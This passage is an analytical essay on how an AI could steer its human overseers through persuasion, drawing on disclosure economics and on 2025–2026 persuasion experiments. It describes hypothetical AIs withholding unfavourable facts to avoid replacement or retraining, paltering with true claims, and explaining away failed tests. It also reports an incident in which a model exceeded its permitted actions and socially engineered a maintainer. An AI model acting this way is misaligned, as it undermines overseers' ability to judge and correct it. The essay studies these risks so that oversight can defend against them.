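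The commenter thought that doing this deliberately should count as manipulation. That seems right, since the sender picks the results for the decision they will cause. The learner was also right to welcome the information, because results from B would improve its choices on average across all the returns it considered possible. But the sender knows the true returns, so it can offer the results only when they will do harm.

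An AI that didn't want to be replaced could use the same method. It would describe the replacement's faults accurately and at length, but wouldn't correct its overseer's overly favorable view of the AI's own record. A content rule could deal with this case by requiring the AI to cover both systems equally, and an inspector could easily see if half of the comparison was missing. It would be harder to write a rule for a decision with dozens of considerations, where the overseer might be mistaken about any of them.

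### Why silence can reveal everything

Economists have a more hopeful result about selective disclosure. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who knows several facts about a product's quality. The salesman can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and the buyer knows the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, where each responds as well as possible to the other, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

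CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning as an unravelling that begins with the best news. Suppose a product has a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume an average grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal their grade. Silence would then suggest a grade between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal theirs too. The average among silent sellers would fall to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would follow. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain from revealing their grade, so buyers could infer that a silent seller has a 1.

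Milgrom's own proof is shorter, and uses the fact that the buyer's possible estimates after a report average out to the estimate before it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never sends a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full facts would. Since the estimate must also be correct on average, it can never be too high either.

This works because the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". An overseer could treat an AI the same way. If the AI described only nine of ten required tests, she would assume that the system had failed the tenth. No choice rule would be needed, because the AI would gain nothing by leaving things out. But the result holds only under certain conditions, and at least one of them will often fail when people oversee AI.

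The listener has to know what the sender could have disclosed. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. If an overseer doesn't know whether the AI ever ran a tenth test, the AI's silence about it may be innocent. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) describes an equilibrium in which some senders first run several uninformative experiments and disclose all the results. They then run one that reveals the truth, and disclose its result only if it is favourable enough. Disclosing the early results presumably makes it harder to tell that anything is missing.

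The listener must also have time for all the evidence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he still loses information. If the billionaire can look at only 20 of 200 photographs, then however sceptical he is, he can't tell a nephew who smiled in exactly 20 from one who smiled in all of them.

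*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) changes Milgrom's model by giving the listener a finite number of possible actions, such as approving or refusing, and finds that the sender can then sometimes do as well as if he had committed to a disclosure rule in advance. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer will buy at an expected quality of 0.7. If sellers reveal everything, 30% of them make a sale. If they state only whether their quality is at least 0.4, those who can truthfully say it is have an average quality of 0.7, and 60% make a sale. A seller whose quality is 0.9 has no reason to be more precise because the buyer is already buying. The buyer can prevent this by demanding an exact figure and treating any vague answer as the lowest quality it allows. Both outcomes are equilibria, so an overseer's policy on vague answers could determine which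 one she gets.

Finally, full disclosure can fail because the sender isn't sure what the audience wants to hear. *Silence is Safest* takes its title from this case. This exception should matter less for an AI that predicts its overseer well.

### Taking away the sender's discretion

When a listener can't see all the evidence, it may help to let someone other than the sender decide what she sees. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies a sender who can verifiably disclose some but not all of his information. It shows that, under certain circumstances, rules that limit his freedom to choose what to disclose make disclosure more informative and so improve decisions. Such rules govern only his selection of evidence, since everything he could have shown was already true.

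An invented example shows why the circumstances matter. A system is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the overseer sees one test result. She approves the system if it passed and rejects it if it failed. An easy test passes 80% of sound systems and 40% of faulty ones. A hard test passes 60% of sound systems and 20% of faulty ones. The AI either must report a test that a rule fixed in advance, or chooses among several independent tests and reports a pass if it has one. The table shows the share of systems that the overseer judges correctly.

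| | A rule fixes the test | The AI picks from two | The AI picks from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 70% | 66% | 50% |
| Hard tests | 70% | 74% | 55% |

With two easy tests, the AI can show a pass for 96% of sound systems but also for 64% of faulty ones, and the overseer does worse than under the fixed rule. With two hard tests, she does better than under that rule, because a sound system that was unlucky in one test gets a second chance, while a faulty one seldom passes either. So giving the AI a little discretion over which result to show can be useful. With ten tests to choose from, almost every faulty system has a pass to show, and the overseer does little better than chance. Knowing exactly how the AI selects results doesn't help her, because she never sees the ones that would have distinguished the systems.

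An AI that reports on a complicated system will have far more than ten true things to choose from, which favours a fixed rule for what it reports. But whoever writes the rule needs to know which tests are worth reporting. If only the AI has noticed that the seventh test exposes a dangerous fault, a rule that makes it report the first test keeps the overseer from finding out, even if the AI is completely trustworthy.

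Fishman and Hagerty (2003) found that firms may not volunteer information if too few customers would understand it, and that a duty to disclose then benefits at least some customers. They expected to find such duties mainly for information that is relatively hard to understand. Evidence about the inner workings of an AI system is surely hard to understand, but a duty to disclose it won't by itself enable an overseer to understand it.

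### Explaining facts that everyone already knows

Even if the overseer has every fact, the AI can influence how she interprets them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who add no data and only propose ways to interpret the data that listeners already have. In the model, listeners prefer the interpretation that better explains the data, given what they believed beforehand.

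Suppose an overseer is initially 70% confident that a system is sound and needs to be 60% confident to approve it. She believes that a sound system passes each test 90% of the time and a faulty one 60% of the time. The system fails four tests and then passes six, which reduces her confidence to 9%. The AI then suggests that the test equipment was broken and failed everything until a repair after the fourth test, which left it passing everything. Under this explanation, the results were certain whether or not the system was sound, so her confidence returns to 70%. The explanation also fits the results about 2,500 times better than her original assumptions do, because the AI made it up after seeing the results.

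Bayes' rule limits what such a story can do. The listener's new belief in a hypothesis can't exceed her old belief divided by the probability of the known facts under that story. A story that makes the facts certain can at most return the overseer to her original 70%. To raise her confidence to 90%, the AI would need a story that made the facts no more than 78% likely, which she would find less compelling. Schwartzstein and Sunderam identify this trade-off between how well an interpretation fits the facts and how far it can move beliefs. The trade-off limits how far a persuader can push someone towards a new conclusion, but it does little to stop him from explaining away bad news.

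Telling the overseer the correct interpretation may not be enough to protect her. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, real events are partly random, so the correct interpretation can fit the data poorly, and listeners then often adopt a wrong one that fits better. They also found that a persuader with several listeners does better if he can send each one a private, tailored message. An AI that talks to every member of a review board separately would be well placed to do this.

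Content rules offer little help here, because the AI doesn't have to state anything false or omit anything true. It might help more to have the AI commit to an interpretation before the results come in, as researchers do when they register a clinical trial. The AI would then have to say in advance what four early failures would mean. Real overseers may also be harder to persuade than the listeners in the model, who don't discount a story because someone invented it after the fact.

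### What a convincing argument is worth

An overseer who finds an argument convincing can treat her own reaction as a piece of evidence and ask how much it is worth. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, where a 30% probability corresponds to odds of 3 to 7:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance that the argument convinces her if the claim is true ÷ chance that it convinces her if the claim is false).

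For Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the ratio in brackets is 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3. Multiplying the original odds of 3/7 by this ratio gives even odds, which is why the judge only just convicts. For the prosecutor with twenty tests, the ratio is only about 1.14. If an AI could convince the overseer of 99% of true claims and 98% of false ones, the ratio would be 1.01, and being convinced should raise her probability that a claim is true from 30% to only 30.2%. If the ratio were 1, her probability should not change at all.

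The formula doesn't include how compelling the argument feels. A clumsy speaker who persuades her of 20% of true claims and 2% of false ones has a ratio of 10, so she learns a lot on the rare occasions when he succeeds. A valid proof has an even higher ratio, because false claims have no valid proofs. If an AI becomes more persuasive mainly by getting better at arguing for falsehoods, the overseer learns less from each of its successes.

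The overseer may still learn something from the AI's choice of what to argue for. Suppose an AI can convince her of anything, but argues for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3. This comes entirely from the AI's habits, not the quality of its reasoning, so she would have learned just as much if it had only told her that the claim was true. The argument may make her feel that she has judged for herself when she is relying on the AI's word.

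The blogger Scott Alexander described a human version of this problem in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals of those rebuttals. He got out of this by reading other cranks, whose theories each seemed practically proven but contradicted one another, so most had to be false. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what the professors of archaeology believe. If false arguments sound as good to him as true ones, he wrote, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", which corresponds to a ratio of 1 in the formula.

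Alexander takes this attitude only toward notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He thinks most people are right to apply it more widely, because almost any clever speaker could argue them into almost anything. An overseer faced with a superhuman persuader might be equally vulnerable on every subject, including her own field.

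His experience with the cranks also suggests a rough way to estimate the ratio. An overseer could ask an AI to argue for several claims that can't all be true, and count how many convince her. If most do, she shouldn't put much weight on the next argument she finds convincing. But the AI could argue badly on purpose during the test to keep her trust.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper from Cambridge, extends the worry to argument in general. It predicts that AI will be far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and it says it is plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful because of technical problems in training. If highly persuasive AI-generated arguments become common, the paper argues, they will undermine our warrant for any belief we form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. For example, someone who learns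 that red lamps are lighting a wall can no longer conclude that the wall is red just because it looks red, though it may still be red. Likewise, someone who learns that an argument probably came from a machine able to argue for anything loses the support the argument seemed to give, even if its conclusion is true. Where people can't tell which arguments came from such machines, honest human arguments also lose some of their force.

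### The cost of distrust

We can use the prosecutor's figures to calculate what an overseer would gain or lose by ignoring arguments altogether. A judge who acquits everyone is right in 70 cases out of 100. Against Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor she loses nothing by doing this, since she would also be right in 70 cases if she listened. An unsuspecting judge who listens to the prosecutor with twenty tests is right in fewer than 40, so she would do much better to ignore him. But if the investigator is honest and always finds the truth, a judge who listens is right every time, and ignoring him would lead to 30 wrong verdicts. If she can't tell the honest investigator from the one with twenty tests, she should listen only if the chance that he is honest is at least about 51%.

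So distrust is useful when an adviser is likely to be steering, but it wastes the help of a good one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists stubbornness against persuasion among the risks of advanced AI, alongside super-persuasion. Even if AI persuasion changed nobody's views, it could spoil uses of AI that would otherwise be extremely helpful for reasoning and finding things out. According to the same work, AI might discover radical new truths about the world, and people who had learned to disregard surprising arguments would be slow to accept them. Alexander similarly concedes that people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He is glad that some people are like this and others aren't. A single overseer can't be both at once,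 although a group might divide the roles.

Distrust also protects people only from arguments they recognise as arguments. The learner that switched from option B to option A drew its own conclusion from four accurate results, without hearing any argument.

An overseer who ignores every argument in effect chooses whatever happens by default. That is safe if the default is to keep a new system switched off, but less safe if the system is already running and somebody has to argue for correcting it. An AI that wanted to avoid retraining would then benefit from an overseer who no longer believed even sound arguments for retraining it.

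## AI against expert human persuaders: the experiments of 2025 and 2026

Two large sets of experiments have measured how well today's AI systems persuade real people. Economic models can't show this, because they describe how selected evidence would affect an ideally rational listener. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, led both sets. The earlier one tests what makes an AI persuasive, and the later one compares AI with expert human persuaders.

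### The contest

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers four preregistered experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three experiments, a listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Software chose at random whether the persuader was an AI or a person, and nobody told the listener which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many points more favourable listeners ended up than the control group. The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

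The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The third experiment added professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations of this kind in their careers.

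| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The most persuasive individual human in the first two experiments, a coached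 debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more.

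### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI replied almost at once with 294 words. The second experiment added an AI that wrote about as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did. This AI had no measurable lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

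The number of claims probably explains much of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Listeners thought the restricted AI had weaker arguments and taught them less. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect. After controlling for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. However, they did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed. Long, fast messages may also work because they give listeners less opportunity to think of objections.

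The unrestricted AI's result counts as superhuman persuasion if "the same conditions" means only that both sides may write as much as they can in the conversation, but not if they must also write at the same speed. The unrestricted comparison is more relevant to an overseer, because an AI will normally write at full speed unless someone limits it.

A limit on length and speed is also a content rule that an inspector can enforce with a word counter and a clock. Some proposals for safe AI restrict answers much more severely. The experiment gives some support to such rules, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The experiment also does not show what would happen if the AI were better at predicting its listener.

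One explanation the researchers consider is that a longer list of claims is more likely to include one that persuades a particular listener. For example, if each claim had a 5% chance of persuading the listener (an invented figure), a list of twelve would succeed 46% of the time and a list of 37 would succeed 85% of the time. If this explanation is right, sending many claims makes up for not knowing which one will work. A limit on length would then do less to restrain an AI that could predict the right claim and send only that one.

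### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already identified information as the main source of an AI's persuasive power. Their study, published in *Science*, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its strategy, any training in persuasion and whether it had details about the listener, to compare how much each mattered.

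Of the eight strategies tested, an instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The AI did worse than with the plain instruction when it fitted its case to the listener's moral values or drew out the listener's views before arguing. Each additional claim the AI made was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

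The researchers also trained a model to predict how far a reply would shift a listener's belief. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is steering, much like the example of the thousand true messages, except that the drafts did not have to be true. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, but only about 0.6 for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts differed less from one another.

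The formula from that example implies that the best of a thousand drafts would stand about twice as far above the average as the best of 12. Choosing from a thousand would therefore raise the gain from 2.3 points to roughly 4.6, if the predictions were no better and the drafts no more varied. An AI would need better predictions or more varied drafts to gain much more. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method could do better, since it chose only among drafts that followed the same strategy.

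The training that developers give a model after the initial stage also mattered. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but differed in this training were 3.5 points apart, while the researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add 1.6 points.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the AI moved opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

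The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. This gives some reason to expect that an AI could stay persuasive without saying anything false, and experiments could test this by restricting an AI to accurate statements. Listeners in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* were also poor at detecting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had made things up, and true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

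### How much it helps to know the listener

To steer an overseer by predicting her reactions, an AI has to know how she will react. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether information about the listener made an AI more persuasive. Depending on the experiment, the AI or the model choosing its replies received the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also details such as age, education and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

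Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the value of the information. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personality or values can outperform generic ones, but that some large studies find little benefit over a strong generic prompt. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the reader did worse than generic appeals. An AI that misjudges its overseer might therefore be more persuasive with a generic message.

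Researchers have tested more directly how well AI predicts individuals by building "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports some of the best results, in which twins built from interviews and surveys predicted people's answers to other survey questions 86% as well as people's own earlier answers did.

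Much of this success may come from knowing what people are like in general. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins built from detailed personal data were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for twins given only demographic information and 62.9% for random answers. The detailed twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.2 with those of the real people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting personality from a person's writing often stayed close to the population average, although GPT-4 did better for some traits.

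The weak predictor in the thousand-message example also had a correlation of 0.2, and gained 6 to 7 points. But the twins' correlation measures how well they captured differences between people answering the same question. To steer one overseer, an AI has to predict how different messages would affect her.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked listeners for their opinion after every message from an AI. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest shifted a long way early on and then drifted partly back. Ordinary language models playing the listener did not reproduce these patterns and responded too readily to a naive persuader, so an AI that rehearsed its case on such a simulated overseer could easily overestimate its effect on a real one. The researchers also built a simulator that tracks related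 beliefs and updates them with each argument. Another language model judged its conversations to be as human as real ones, but a simulator can seem human without predicting what a particular person will do.

This evidence only weakly supports the premise that an AI can foresee which message will lead its overseer to which verdict. The measured advantage over human experts comes mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly, and personalisation adds only a small benefit. That may be because current systems can't tell what would work on a particular person, which would be reassuring. Or it may be because people respond to much the same messages, in which case an AI could find out what works on thousands of other people and use it on an overseer it knows nothing about. The 2026 researchers found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups of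 listeners they examined, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it.

### A lead of some points and the power to choose the verdict

The AI's lead of four to eight points is large for research on persuasion, but far short of the power in Armstrong's thought experiment, where an AI can convince anyone of anything in an hour. Just under half (48%) of the listeners who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

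The proposals were also well suited to persuasion, because reasonable people disagree about them, the debaters had picked them as promising, and the listeners had no responsibility for the result. An AI that could secure any verdict would have to persuade nearly everyone, on either side of a question, and against strong evidence. Moore and colleagues tested a small part of this by having the AI argue against whichever side each listener favoured. On average the listeners moved towards the AI's side, but many hardly moved.

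An AI with more limited persuasive power can still decide a close case, but requiring several people to agree would make that harder. If three overseers were initially opposed and each had an independent 48% chance of changing their mind, the AI would persuade all three only 11% of the time. Their chances would not be independent if the same message worked on all of them or they discussed it with one another.

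*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) suggests another way AI could become superhumanly persuasive. It could be exceptionally good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the listener, and then show the listener true evidence of the benefit. This might make an AI very influential without letting it persuade people of whatever it liked. If shutting the AI down really was best for the overseer, the AI could not use this method to argue honestly for staying on. But it could look for a compromise the overseer would prefer to a shutdown, such as a restriction that left it running.

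### Outside the laboratory

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This judgement also covers skills such as building relationships and influencing large audiences. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to experiments in contrived settings, and doubts that donations of less than £1 reveal much about ordinary giving. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what AI can do, because ethical rules limit them. In a covert study on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, accounts run by GPT-4o ranked around the 98th percentile of users, and some of them invented personal histories.

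Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections. One campaign's chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they texted. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, but Republicans did worse than the polls had suggested. Tadepalli also notes that the foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject failed to reach real audiences. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

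The reply rate is good evidence that attention is hard to get. The election result is much weaker evidence, since many things affect an election and advertisements differ from conversations. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also treats getting attention as the harder part of persuasion. It cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly change what it can do.

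These obstacles give little protection to an overseer who works with an AI every day. She can't ignore the AI's reports, because reading them is part of her job. People who review other people's work are in a similar position. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to make the maintainer of an open-source project accept malicious code. The maintainer's role already included considering contributions, so the model didn't need to win the public's attention.

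The effects fade, though perhaps too late to help the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a follow-up survey of listeners' opinions in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month.

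An overseer who approves a system on the day she reads the AI's report gets no benefit from this. A waiting period might help, but these follow-ups don't show how much of the effect remains after a day or a week. The AI might also renew the effect with its next report. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

An overseer's own knowledge is likely to help her somewhat in resisting an AI's persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But an overseer who knows a great deal about AI in general may still depend on the system for facts about its own behaviour.

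Familiarity could favour either the human or the AI. All the persuaders in the experiments were strangers to their listeners, and the researchers say that the AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already trusts. A colleague of many years might therefore be more persuasive than a champion debater. But an AI in daily use also becomes familiar. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which personalisation made users more inclined to see an AI as a friend than as a tool. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, reports that people in AISI's long-term studies sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Both results suggest that a single conversation with a stranger is a poor model of an overseer's situation, though neither shows that an overseer would approve a faulty system out of attachment.

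Competing voices are the most useful of these protections, and an organisation can provide them. Voters hear from rival campaigns, newspapers and their families, whereas the listeners in the experiments heard only one side during the conversation. An overseer can hear from colleagues and outside testers, if those people have their own access to the evidence. If colleagues have read only the AI's summary, their second opinion will mostly repeat the AI's. In the forum discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, one writer warns that an AI might also influence a person's allies and nearly all the information they see.

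## Whether a rule of accuracy stops an AI from steering: experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't strictly require their AI persuaders to be truthful, so their experiments can't show how persuasive an AI would remain if everything it said had to be true.

Two groups of experiments come closer to an answer. One has chatbots argue about conspiracy theories, where the evidence usually strongly favours one side. The other gives AI advisers a hidden preference, sometimes on questions where either answer is reasonable.

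### Arguing against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with GPT-4 could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory, responding to the participant's own reasons, and the participant rated the statement again. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. The effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, while earlier attempts to correct such beliefs mostly had modest effects.

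The participants thought they were talking to a neutral AI, so they might have been deferring to it rather than responding to its arguments. To find out what made the AI persuasive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, reported in *Just the Facts*. The AI was about as persuasive when the researchers warned participants that it would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single message written for that participant. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference either. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning.

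A content rule ought to allow this kind of influence. The influence also passes Breakey's sunlight test, because it still worked after the researchers disclosed the AI's aim.

In another version, the researchers told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and participants' belief fell by about as much as when it was told to persuade. This suggests that an overseer would lose little by imposing a choice rule against aiming at a verdict when the evidence clearly favours one side. But the researchers still told the AI to give counterarguments, so it wasn't free to conclude that the participant was right.

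### Arguing for them

The same method can work in the opposite direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. A fact-checking AI judged 91% of these theories false and 2% true. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and only the third required the AI to be accurate.

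| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard safeguards, lying allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard safeguards, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

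When the AI was free to lie, it was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them. Listeners didn't notice anything wrong. They rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and thought it equally unbiased in both cases.

The instruction to be accurate made the AI more than 60% less effective at promoting a theory, but had little effect on how well it refuted one. There seem to be two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it began setting out accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory but raised belief by only seven to eight points, 64% of the standard model's effect.

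Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the AI switching sides, but based on their figures, its weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. If the AI had always promoted the theory, but with 64% of the standard effect, the average gain would still have dropped from 11.9 points to about 7.6. That drop is more than half of the total reduction.

An AI instructed to be accurate could also still influence which way its listeners went. When the standard model was allowed to lie, people ended up about 25 points apart depending on which side it argued. With the accuracy instruction, the gap was between 15 and 16 points. Most of that remaining gap came from refuting theories that were nearly all false, so the remaining influence was mostly beneficial. Someone who knew only that the AI's statements were accurate would still have had some reason to ask which side it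 was arguing.

### Misleading people with true claims

Some of the claims in the third experiment were still false, so the 4.6 points don't measure the effect of true claims alone. But belief also rose by about five points in the quarter of those conversations with the highest accuracy scores, so the false claims probably don't explain the whole effect. Costello and colleagues think the AI was *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false, much as Armstrong's valet does with photographs.

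In the two experiments that allowed lying, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations. These gains are close to the experiments' overall averages and more than twice the gain under the accuracy instruction. The instruction may therefore have done more than remove false claims, perhaps by making the AI more cautious or more likely to mention facts on the other side. If so, only checking claims one by one would reduce the gain in belief by less than the instruction did. The comparison is uncertain, however, because even the most accurate conversations with a model that was free to lie may have contained more falsehoods than typical conversations under the instruction.

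Paltering may also be harder to undo. After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims, and belief in the theory fell below where it had started. If every claim had been true, a correction would have had to supply the missing context, and somebody would first have had to notice that it was missing.

A fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. About 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude was at least as persuasive as the other two despite making a smaller share of false claims, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points.

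That experiment didn't test how persuasive these models would be if they had to promote a theory accurately. A model better than GPT-4o at finding suggestive truths might keep more than 64% of its persuasive effect under that requirement.

### An honest agent that takes sides

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts each worked with Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, on choices where both options were defensible. An AI arguing for a false theory soon runs short of true things to say, but Claude Code didn't have this problem because there was a reasonable case for either option. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who ran the trial, explain in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* that they wanted to know whether experts defer to AI on such judgement calls, and whether they realise it.

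The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend a subsidised advice service to all its farms or discontinue it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says the cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. To estimate the gain, the analysts first had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

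- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms by adjusting for their differences, or by comparing how much each group changed over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to give every farm equal weight or weight farms by how much they produce.

A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent's hidden instructions were to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly went against the option it favoured.

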